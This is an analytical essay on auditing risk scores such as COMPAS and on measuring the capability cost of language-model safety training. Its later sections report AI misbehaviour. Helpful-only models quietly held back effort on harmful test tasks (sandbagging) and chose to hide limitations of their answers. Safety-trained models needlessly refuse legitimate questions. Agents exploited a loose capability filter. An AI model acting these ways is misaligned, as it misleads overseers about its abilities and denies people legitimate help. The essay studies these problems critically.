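COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica obtained scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Tan and colleagues used ProPublica's data to audit COMPAS.

The mimic and outcome models gave largely similar results for how risk varied with the number of prior offences, and with age between 20 and 70. They differed for defendants aged 18 and 19, whom COMPAS treated as low risk even though this group seemed to reoffend the most. COMPAS also rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes supported, and it overestimated the risk of women relative to men.

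Some of these differences are based on few people. Only 3% of the sample were between 18 and 20, and only 0.5% were over 70, another group on which the models disagreed. Tan and colleagues suggest that COMPAS may be deliberately simple at extreme ages, or may be unable to represent how youth interacts with features such as the charge, but they do not claim to know which explanation is right.

Lending Club, an online lender, graded the loans it financed. Using loans from 2007 to 2011, Tan and colleagues found that having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the US housing crisis, than for later ones. The mimic model showed a much weaker version of this pattern, possibly because the company updated its score cautiously and with a delay. The outcomes cover only loans that Lending Club financed, so this audit has the same problem of missing outcomes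 that complicates credit validation inside banks.

### What the audit data leave out

An auditor may not have all the information used to compute a score. Tan and colleagues test for this by training one model to predict the score and another to predict the outcome, then checking whether their errors are correlated. Suppose COMPAS uses a defendant's history of drug use, which also helps to predict reoffending, but the audit data omit it. Both models will then make larger errors on the people for whom drug use matters, so their errors will be correlated.

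| Score | Mimic model's typical error | Outcome model's AUC | Correlation of errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 2.01 on a scale of 1–10 | 0.74 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Lending Club | 2.60 on a scale of 2–36 | 0.69 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Chicago Police | 17.2 on a scale of 0–500 | 0.95 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| New York stops | 0.00 on a scale of 0–5 | 0.85 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Only COMPAS shows clear signs of a missing feature. Its mimic model was also poor, with a typical error of 2.01. If scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, guessing the average every time would give an error of about 2.9, which is not much worse. More flexible models did no better, and adding 3,000 people to the training data only cut the error from 2.0 to 1.98, so the problem seems to be missing features more than too few people.

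The test can miss a feature that the score uses but that has nothing to do with reoffending, and an auditor would particularly want to know about such a feature. Leaving it out makes the mimic model worse but not the outcome model, so the two models' errors need not be correlated.

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) consider this sort of analysis of COMPAS invalid because so many inputs are missing. According to the COMPAS documentation, the general score uses 12 questionnaire items about work and education and 10 about substance abuse, and the public data contain none of them. If those answers are correlated with age, the mimic model will attribute their effect to age.

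Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest COMPAS score at each age. Those scores should belong to people with no criminal history before the current arrest and nothing else that raises their risk, so age alone should determine them. The lowest scores followed a curve, although the practitioner's guide from Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, describes a formula in which age has a linear effect. After subtracting this curve, they found that race added little to predictions of the remaining score. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account, but acknowledge that they cannot verify their assumptions without access to the model.

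*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), a reply to commentaries, reports Northpointe's response that the guide was an informal description. The company also told Rudin and colleagues that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had used charges. Even the number of inputs is unclear to outsiders. *Official Response to Science Advances*, published under Northpointe's trading name, equivant, states that the risk score uses six, while Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questionnaire items behind the violent-crime version. One input can combine several answers, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

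The criticism is strong against any claim about COMPAS's formula, because the mimic model's curve for race may reflect missing answers about work and so cannot show whether COMPAS uses race. But the outcome model lacks the same answers, so it too will attribute to race whatever they would add to predicting reoffending. If the mimic model still assigns Black defendants more risk than the outcome model does, COMPAS has a problem whatever its formula, because it is rating them as riskier than their later records support, compared with other defendants who look the same in the data.

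### Later checks and extensions

The curves also depend on how the auditor trains the models. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of additive model on the COMPAS data. Two of them differed by less than half a percent in overall prediction loss, yet one showed a clear effect of race and the other almost none. The second relied on a few strong features, which can absorb the effect of race if they are correlated with race. A flat curve for race is therefore weak evidence that a score is unbiased. Chang and colleagues recommend models that spread weight over many features for finding possible bias.

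Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. This left too many reoffenders in the two-year outcome data and raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Barenstein found little effect on false positive and false negative rates. If the extra reoffenders resembled the others, the error would mainly raise the outcome model's constant rather than change its curves, but confirming this would require retraining the model on corrected data.

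Auditors who can send cases to a model are in a better position, because they can change one input at a time. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra query access to 32 models that predict outcomes after a stroke. They had planted one flaw in each of 24 of the models. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, though a script written for the purpose found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of those that the researchers could check failed a test against the audited model's average behaviour.

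Liu and Yang then checked 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra had found in the unaltered models. Only 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. An accurate description of a model can thus include a lot of noise that the model learned, and only outcome data can show which relationships are real. *P2NIA* (2025) shows that even an auditor with query access can get a biased estimate of how fair a platform's model is if they do not know what population the platform serves.

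### How much of the achievable improvement a model captures

A feature-by-feature comparison shows where a score departs from the outcomes, but not how much accuracy it loses overall. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose a general measure for this. They developed it for theories of human behaviour, but it applies to any constrained model:

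completeness = (naive error − constrained model's error) ÷ (naive error − lowest achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a crude rule, such as predicting the average for everyone. The lowest achievable error is what an ideal model would get from the same features, and it can be estimated by the error of a flexible model. A completeness of 0% means the constrained model is no better than the naive rule, and 100% means no model could do better with those features.

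Take four equal groups of defendants, with invented rates. The constrained model must add the same amount for prior offences at every age:

| Group | Actual reoffending rate | Constrained model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25, no prior offences | 40% | 30% |
| Under 25, prior offences | 50% | 60% |
| 25 or over, no prior offences | 10% | 20% |
| 25 or over, prior offences | 60% | 50% |

The error here is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting reoffending as 1 and not reoffending as 0. Predicting 40% for everyone gives an error of 0.240. A flexible model that learns each group's actual rate gets 0.205, and the constrained model gets 0.215. So:

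completeness = (0.240 − 0.215) ÷ (0.240 − 0.205) = 0.025 ÷ 0.035 ≈ 71%

Because of the constraint, the model misses the other 29% of the achievable improvement. It removes only about a tenth of the naive error, but most of the remaining error can't be predicted from age and prior offences, so no model using only those inputs could remove it. Comparing the constrained model with perfect prediction would therefore make it look misleadingly poor.

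*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, gives a real example using a well-known theory of how people value lotteries. The theory had an error of 67.38, compared with 103.81 for the naive rule and 65.58 for the flexible model, which predicted the average past answer for each lottery. The theory was therefore 95% complete, and much better predictions would require new features.

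A high completeness figure may only mean that the constrained model is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure of restrictiveness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains that this measure tests how well a model can fit made-up datasets. Completeness also depends on the choice of cases. In the 2019 work, one theory of how people play games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% on another.

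### When the flexible model falls short

If the flexible model has too little data, it will not reach the lowest achievable error. The denominator of the completeness ratio is then too small, and the constrained model looks more complete than it is. Fudenberg and colleagues' data on invented coin flips show how large this overstatement can be. People made up strings of eight flips, and the models predicted the last flip from the first seven. Always predicting 50% gives an error of 0.25. The better of two theories had an error of 0.2492, and a table of what usually followed each of the 128 possible openings had an error of 0.2441, so the theory was 14% complete.

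With 30% of the strings, the table's average error was 0.2479. If the theory's error stayed at 0.2492, its completeness would appear to be 38%, even though the theory had not improved. With 10% of the strings, or about 17 per opening, the table's error was 0.2592. That is worse than always predicting 50%, so the formula gives a meaningless negative number.

A sensible check is to retrain the flexible model on growing shares of the data and see whether its error is still falling. In the coin-flip data, training on all the strings instead of 90% of them lowered the error by only 0.0002. For COMPAS, Tan and colleagues had fewer than 7,000 people, and a random forest predicted reoffending no better than the additive model did. The features may have held little more information, or there may have been too few people for a flexible model to find it.

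Missing features cause a different error, because completeness is always relative to the features in the data. An auditor who recorded only the number of heads in the first seven flips would have taken 0.2464 for the lowest achievable error, although the full sequence allowed 0.2441. A secret score may also use information that the auditor lacks. It could then predict better than the auditor's flexible model and appear more than 100% complete, which would mainly reflect gaps in the audit data.

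### When the recorded outcome is biased

More data and more features do not help if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of the real one. Courts care about whether a defendant commits another crime, but the records show whether the police made another arrest. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in one neighbourhood and three-quarters in the other, so the recorded rates are 20% and 30%. A flexible outcome model will predict a higher risk for people in the second neighbourhood, and more data will make that prediction more precise without correcting it.

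An audit based on these records would wrongly conclude that a score treating the two neighbourhoods equally was too lenient on the second, and it would find no fault with a score that copied the difference in arrests. Completeness would have the same defect, because a constraint that kept neighbourhood out of the model would appear to reduce accuracy.

Tan and colleagues warn that past discrimination may have biased the outcomes in the COMPAS data. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the outcome model overestimates Black defendants' risk. COMPAS rated them as even riskier, so it would overestimate their risk by more than the audit found. The agreement about prior offences would also be less reassuring, because arrests shape both the criminal record and the later outcome. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) notes that a criminal record can carry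 forward earlier unjust treatment.

Removing race from the inputs would not fix biased outcomes, because other features can act as proxies for race, as they can in a credit model. Tan and colleagues gave race to both of their models so that any pattern involving race would be visible. The models are harmless as audit tools, but the outcome model would be a poor replacement for COMPAS, because it uses race as an input and was trained on the same arrests.

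Convictions might be a better record than arrests or charges, and Rudin and colleagues favour them for risk scores, though they lacked complete conviction data. Convictions still depend on whom the police arrest, but an auditor can calculate how unequal policing would have to be to explain a result. If recorded reoffending rates are 20% in one neighbourhood and 30% in another, reoffenders in the second would need to be one and a half times as likely to be arrested as those in the first for policing to explain the whole difference. Surveys of victims or studies of local policing could help show whether a ratio that large is plausible.

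## Measuring what safety training costs a language model

An outside auditor of a secret score has to infer a constraint's effect from the score's outputs. A language model's developer can instead keep a copy of the model from before safety training and compare it with the later version to measure the alignment tax. Published estimates since 2021 range from a loss of 39 percentage points to a small gain. Much of that variation comes from differences in the safety data, the training method and the model used as the baseline.

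### Early estimates

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) reported an early measurement at Anthropic of how a prompt, rather than training, affected models' test performance. They placed 14 fictional conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each test question. Small models usually did worse on language and coding tests with this prompt, presumably because it confused them. The larger models, up to 52 billion parameters (learned weights), did about as well with it as without it.

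Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, measured the effect of actual training. At OpenAI, they turned GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, into an assistant called InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers people had written. They then trained a separate model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used reinforcement learning to push GPT-3 toward those answers. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and translation from French to English.

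The researchers greatly reduced these losses by mixing more of the old training into the new. During reinforcement learning, some updates still trained the model to predict ordinary text, as in GPT-3's original training. People liked the answers just as much. The models in both studies are now outdated, but developers of newer methods still have models practise old skills while learning new behaviour.

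### The *Safety Tax* experiment

A *reasoning model* writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues asked in *Safety Tax* (2025) whether such a model can become safer without becoming worse at reasoning. They mainly studied s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model. Other researchers had made it by training Qwen-32B-instruct, a conventional chat model, on worked examples of reasoning.

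Huang and colleagues trained copies of s1.1-32B for five epochs on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, comparing two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The examples in SafeChain contain long and varied reasoning about each request.

They measured reasoning with AIME24 (30 competition problems in mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). For harmfulness, they put 1,000 new harmful questions to each model, and an automatic classifier counted the harmful answers. All figures are percentages:

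| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, so the model scored worse on these tests than the chat model it came from. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and reduced accuracy by 7.1 points.

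The loss from DirectRefusal is far too large to be chance, but the loss from SafeChain is less certain. The average gives the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH500. After SafeChain training, the model solved only three fewer AIME problems, which accounts for nearly half of the 7.1-point drop in the average. It solved 21 fewer MATH500 problems, a drop of 4.2 points, which is a little over two standard errors if we ignore that the model answered the same questions before and after training. The loss is therefore probably real, though perhaps smaller than the average suggests.

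Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models built from the same chat model. Each lost about 15 points after DirectRefusal training. After SafeChain training, the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost only 1 point, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers. The other model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points after SafeChain training. That loss is 16 questions out of 198 and could be partly chance. If it is real, it can hardly be a result of the model becoming safer, because its rate of harmful answers did not fall (29.5% before, 30.5% after).

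Such figures can vary widely between runs of the same recipe. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, later trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal as well. The model's GPQA score fell by 25 points, much as before, but its MATH500 score fell by only 18 points, against 43 in the original study. The scores before safety training were almost identical, so the difference came from the training or from how the two teams tested the trained model. A validator who wants a dependable figure should train several copies.

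### What a sound estimate compares

Any further training can make a model forget things, whether or not the training is about safety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes such forgetting, which overwrites knowledge by accident, from an alignment tax, in which the knowledge remains but is harder to bring out. A drop in a test score looks the same in both cases. A sound estimate therefore needs a control, which Huang and colleagues did not have. The validator starts from one *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model, trains one version on safety data and another on an equal amount of neutral data, and computes:

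alignment tax = score after neutral training − score after safety training

Suppose the checkpoint scores 63, the version trained on neutral data scores 59, and the version trained on safety data scores 56. A before-and-after comparison would show a drop of 7 points, but any training of that length would have lowered the score by 4, so only 3 points are due to the safety data.

Deciding which examples count as neutral is hard. They should match the safety data in number, length and format, and the training settings should be the same. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), which studies the reverse problem of reasoning training weakening safety, used mathematics examples as a control. The researchers acknowledge that this control changed both the source and the format of the data, so it could not isolate the effect of either.

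DirectRefusal is a clear example of this problem because its chains of thought are one sentence long. If the neutral examples have equally short ones, the control subtracts any harm from teaching the model to think briefly, whereas if they have long ones, that harm counts toward the tax. The short version is better for estimating the harm from refusal training itself, and the long version for estimating the harm from this dataset as a whole. Running both would take little compute, since the DirectRefusal training took Huang and colleagues ten minutes on eight GPUs.

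The choice of the "before" model matters even more. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues use the pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, as the "before" model. If a developer then trains that model to follow instructions as well as to be safe, the comparison mixes the effects of both. A pretrained model may respond to an exam question by writing more exam questions, so instruction training can raise its score a lot without adding any knowledge.

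The *Safety Tax* results show how misleading this can be. Reasoning training raised the original chat model's average accuracy by 22.6 points, from 40.8% to 63.4%, and safety training with SafeChain then lowered it by 7.1 points, to 56.3%. A validator who had only the original and final models would see accuracy rise from 40.8% to 56.3%, and might conclude that safety training had not reduced accuracy or had even improved it.

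Comparisons can also overstate how much capability a model loses to safety training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites, as evidence of an alignment tax, a finding that base models outperform their aligned versions on reasoning benchmarks. Unless the two versions differ only in safety training, that finding cannot show how much of the loss safety training caused. Likewise, most of InstructGPT's training taught it to carry out ordinary requests, such as writing stories and summarizing text, so its losses on translation and reading comprehension may have little to do with safety.

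The tasks have to be legitimate, too, and both versions should run without filters, which cause a separate loss.

A low tax is also meaningless if the training did not make the model safer, as one of Xie and colleagues' results shows. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on DirectRefusal with a low-rank method, which trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Average reasoning accuracy went from 57.8% to 58.0%, an apparent tax of zero. But the share of safe answers stayed at 38.3%, so the training had apparently taught the model almost nothing. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes measuring the capability a model loses when it reaches a fixed safety target.

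Some definitions of the safety tax assume a loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a sacrifice of general performance that "inevitably" follows safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, accept that there may be no loss, but they count any gain as zero, which biases the average upward. If the true tax is zero and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the estimates average zero, but they average 0.8 points once negative values are replaced with zero. A validator should report negative values as they are.

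### How much of the tax is avoidable

Several studies from 2026 confirm that careless safety training can badly damage reasoning, and show that much of the damage is avoidable. Xie and colleagues fully retrained the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 on three safety datasets. Average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with DirectRefusal, 21.1% with R1-ACT and 40.7% with STAR-1.

They suspected the style of the examples was the cause, since other models or people had written them. So they had s1.1 rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. After that, accuracy fell only to 48.7% with DirectRefusal and 42.3% with R1-ACT. Accuracy with STAR-1 improved much less, from 40.7% to 44.1%. Safety was slightly worse in some cases. With DirectRefusal, the average share of safe answers was 96.3% instead of 99.5%.

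In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence for the same explanation. They told a model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, recorded its reasoning and refusal, and trained it on those records without the added instruction. They also trained it on its own answers to harmless prompts. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from its own answers, its average reasoning accuracy barely changed, from 64.9% to 64.4%. When it learned from answers that a similarly sized DeepSeek model had produced by the same method, its accuracy fell by 22.6 points. Both sets of answers taught the model to refuse harmful requests, so the difference must come mainly from which model wrote them. It is therefore hard to attribute the 39-point loss in Xie and colleagues' experiment to safety itself.

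Sun, Liu and colleagues changed the training algorithm. At each step, their method works out one change to the weights that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

corrected safety change = s − [min(0, s·r) ÷ (r·r)] × r

For a toy model with two weights, let r = (1, 0) be the change that improves reasoning and s = (−3, 4) the change that improves safety. The safety change would push the first weight the wrong way for reasoning. Since s·r = −3 and r·r = 1, the corrected change is s − (s·r / r·r)r = (0, 4), which still improves safety but leaves the first weight alone. This protects reasoning only approximately, because it relies on each step being small.

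With this method, average scores on five general tests rose by 1.5 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell by 0.7 for one with 7 billion and rose by 0.5 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion model also lost 6 points on a coding test, so Sun, Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the tax as effectively eliminated. They trained on mathematics and code along with the safety data, and gains from that training could hide a loss caused by the safety data. Their mathematical derivation compares each step with a reasoning-only step, which is the right control, but they report scores relative to the starting model.

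They also applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The drop is small, though very unlikely to be due to chance if they used all 14,042 questions in the standard test.

Safety training seems to lower the scores of larger models less. On the three reasoning tests that Xie and colleagues gave to both sizes of s1.1, DirectRefusal lowered the average score of the 7-billion-parameter model by 47 points and that of the 32-billion-parameter model by 26. Canale reports a similar pattern in earlier work on training with human feedback, which lowered the scores of models below about 10 billion parameters and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. Most such comparisons involve only two to five sizes from one model family, so extrapolating far from them would be unwise.

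### Needless refusals

One of the main drawbacks of safety training is *needless refusal*, when a model refuses a legitimate request. Tests of mathematics and science can miss this problem because they contain few questions that look dangerous. The XSTest benchmark measures it with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

Lee and colleagues report these refusals alongside reasoning accuracy. They used low-rank training throughout, which may explain why DirectRefusal did so much less damage to reasoning than in the experiments with full retraining:

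| Model and safety data | Reasoning accuracy, before → after | Needless refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, DirectRefusal | 45.0% → 40.6% | 5.2% → 83.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, DirectRefusal | 74.5% → 74.3% | 0.8% → 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, DirectRefusal | 76.1% → 78.0% | 0.4% → 37.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, its own answers | 74.5% → 77.2% | 0.8% → 2.8% |

DirectRefusal appears to preserve the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning and improve the 8-billion-parameter model's, but both models now refuse about a third of the harmless XSTest questions. The last row shows that these refusals were avoidable. The model in that row also became much safer, with its harmful answers on one benchmark falling from 38% to 10%.

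The same problem qualifies the favourable results for SAVeR². The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of needless refusals, averaged over three tests, rose from 4.7% to 47.7% after safety training. When Sun, Liu and colleagues added harmless requests to the training data, the rate fell to 22.3%, still almost five times the starting level, and the model's average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

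XSTest consists entirely of borderline questions, so its refusal rates don't measure how often a model refuses requests in everyday use. If 1% of the legitimate requests a model receives resembled these questions, a needless-refusal rate of 32% on XSTest would mean refusing about 0.3% of legitimate requests. These refusals would disproportionately affect people whose work involves such questions, such as nurses asking about overdoses.

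A validator should count needless refusals separately from wrong answers because they have different remedies. A model that refuses too much may need more harmless examples in its safety data, as in the SAVeR² experiment, while one that has started making arithmetic errors needs a different training method. Combining the two into one average would also make the measured loss in performance depend on how many borderline questions the test included.

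### AI researchers and a loose capability filter

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents could find safety training methods largely on their own. The team asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

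Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could see one another's results but could not copy answers from a stronger model. About three-quarters of their methods used the target model's own outputs, the approach that worked well for Xie and for Lee.

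Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception, 67% for jailbreaks and 26% for sycophancy. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the gains carried over to larger models.

Experienced human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the 28 researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure.

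To keep the agents from making a model safer by making it less capable, an evaluator tested each trained model on 300 MMLU questions, 200 grade-school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions, such as a required length or format. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's interval.

This filter was loose enough that a method could pass with a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points, as Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix. The ability to follow precise instructions fell for the winning method on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. If the methods had no effect on this ability and the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The results share five base models and one set of prompts, so the true chance is higher,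 but coincidence is still a poor explanation. Mathematics scores also fell by 10 points for the method that reduced reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. However, MMLU scores held steady or rose on eight of the ten failures.

The agents also had a reason to use up the allowance. They were competing on safety scores, so a slightly safer method that lost 10 points of instruction-following ranked above one that lost fewer. One agent's notes describe a technique as a way to "buy back capability margin", as if ability were something to trade for safety. Chen and colleagues state that the filter rules out a collapse in ability but does not certify that ability is unchanged. The filter also did not test for needless refusals in the ten main experiments, although they added such a check for larger models. One of the runs with this check had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early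 version of Claude Opus 4.8, which reached 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the released model.

The filter could have been stricter without more test questions. Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is much less sensitive than testing the difference directly. For a model that starts at 70% on 200 prompts, a drop must reach about 13 points before the intervals separate, but an ordinary 95% test of the difference would detect a drop of about 9. Both versions of the model answered the same prompts, so the evaluator could have compared them prompt by prompt. If the two versions disagreed on 15% of the prompts, this paired comparison would detect a drop of about 5 points and would have rejected several of the winning methods.

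## Helpful-only models in developers' danger tests

Estimates of the alignment tax use legitimate tasks, on which every refusal is a loss. Developers also test their models on dangerous tasks, which they want the released model to refuse. Those refusals make it hard to measure how much harm the model could help cause if its safeguards failed, so some developers run the tests on a helpful-only model instead.

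### What refusals hide

Suppose a production model faces 100 dangerous tasks. It refuses 90, solves 5 and fails 5, for a score of 5%. If it had attempted the other 90, it might have solved none of them or all of them, so its ability could lie anywhere in this range:

solved ÷ all tasks ≤ share it can solve ≤ (solved + refused) ÷ all tasks

Here the model's success rate without refusals could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, because it refused 90% of the tasks. It solved half of the tasks it attempted, but assuming the same rate for the rest would be risky. Models tend to attempt the requests that look mildest, and those may be easier or harder than the others.

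If a helpful-only version refuses 2 of the tasks and solves 41, the range shrinks to 41–43%. That range applies to the production model only if the two versions have the same abilities. The formula also assumes that a model can't solve any task it attempts and fails. If a model attempts a task without using its full ability, the range will be too low, because its score falls but its refusal count doesn't rise.

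The hidden ability matters because someone could get around the refusals and use it. Bowen and colleagues list several ways to do this, including jailbreak prompts, the fine-tuning services that some developers sell, and theft of the model's weights.

### Which version Anthropic tests

Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted form of the model that Anthropic released in June 2026, is not helpful-only, because it keeps its safety training. For some danger tests Anthropic used a helpful-only version instead:

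| Test | Version |
|---|---|
| Experts probing for help with chemical and biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only version |
| Trials of how much the model helps people plan such weapons | Earlier helpful-only version |
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only version |
| Automated tests relevant to novel biological weapons | Final Mythos 5 |
| A team exercise on a beneficial biology problem | Final Mythos 5 |
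| Automated AI research tasks | Final Mythos 5 |

The last three did not need a helpful-only version, because models with ordinary safety training generally attempt such tasks.

The helpful-only version came from an earlier point in training than the released model. Anthropic did not directly compare their performance, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. That is plausible, but the comparison would take little effort. According to Bowen and colleagues, a version without safeguards should do at least as well as the released one in uncontroversial fields. Anthropic could test this by giving both versions the same few hundred harmless science questions. A clear difference would be a warning that the danger tests had measured a somewhat different model.

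### The review of 2,440 transcripts

Anthropic also checked whether its models were underperforming on these tests. A model could deliberately sandbag to avoid attracting new safeguards, or it could score lower because of leftover refusals, avoidance of harmful requests or behavioural quirks.

The sample consisted of 240 transcripts of Mythos 5 on AI research tasks, 500 on cybersecurity tasks, and 1,700 transcripts of the helpful-only version on automated biology tests. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for sandbagging, which covered signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and any sign that the model had considered them. It gave a second score for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher then read every transcript that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for concern.

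Only nine transcripts did, and eight of them came from the helpful-only version. In six of those eight, the model considered refusing and then decided to make a full effort. In the other two, it wrote in its reasoning that it would not try too hard at a harmful part of the task. In the ninth, a model declined an unfair shortcut that would have made a program look faster than it was.

Anthropic concluded that the final Mythos 5 had shown no concerning sandbagging. It acknowledged that the helpful-only version's behaviour was unintended and made the biology results somewhat less certain.

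Eight transcripts out of 1,700 is about 0.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.9%. That interval is valid only if the transcripts are independent, but they include many attempts at a small number of tests. Both transcripts in which the model planned to hold back came from the same test, so the rate on that test was higher than average. Anthropic does not report how many of the 1,700 transcripts came from that test.

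The count also depends on the grader, because researchers read only the transcripts that Mythos Preview flagged. Anthropic gives no estimate of how many cases Mythos Preview missed. If it caught only one in ten, there would be about 80 transcripts with holding back, or 4.7% of the sample. Even if holding back had turned every one of them from a complete success into a complete failure, the average score would be less than 5 points too low.

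An error of that size could still matter near a threshold. On one automated biology test, Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. The helpful-only version scored 0.77, while two older models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps the scoring rewards, rather than to a real loss of ability. This is probably right, but mild reluctance could also produce such answers, and one cannot tell from the score alone which was the cause. The cause made no difference to the safeguards in this case, because Anthropic already treats the model as able to give significant help with known weapons.

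### Is the effect small?

Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking that the helpful-only version's hesitation had little effect on its conclusions.

First, the hesitation did not seem to change the results. In the cases Anthropic saw, the model neither refused nor did materially worse work. When it planned to hold back on one part of the task, trying harder at that part would have made another part less likely to succeed, and models often make the same compromise for purely practical reasons. However, nobody knows what the model would have produced without the hesitation. Anthropic could estimate this by running the same tasks many times and comparing the scores of attempts with and without hesitation, or by adding an instruction to put full effort into every part.

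Anthropic's second argument is that the helpful-only version readily points out weaknesses in its own work, so experts working with it would notice any hesitation and overcome it. This is fairly convincing for tests in which a person can push back, but automated tests have nobody to do so. There is also evidence against the argument. Chemists who tested the model complained that it presented figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source or invented them. In one transcript Anthropic published, the model decided to keep part of its advice brief. When Anthropic repeated the review for Claude Opus 5 in July, a helpful-only version considered noting some limitations of its answer and decided to "mention nothing about it".

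The strongest reason is that several of the most important tests did not involve harmful tasks. The beneficial biology exercise and the automated tests relevant to novel weapons gave the model no obvious reason to hold back. Anthropic also ran them on the final Mythos 5, so hesitation in the helpful-only version could not have affected their results.

But the exercise also produced the most worrying result of any single test for novel weapons. Two of three teams of general biologists, working with Mythos 5, outperformed all three teams that included specialists. In the trial that asked teams to plan a harmful scenario with the helpful-only version, every plan had critical gaps. This contrast could arise if the model held back on harmful tasks or if the two exercises differed in difficulty, and with so few teams it is weak evidence either way. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 falls short of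 the threshold for novel weapons, but described this judgment as much less clear than for earlier models. A modest underestimate of the model's abilities would therefore matter more in the tests on novel weapons than in those on known weapons.

### Not quite the same model minus refusals

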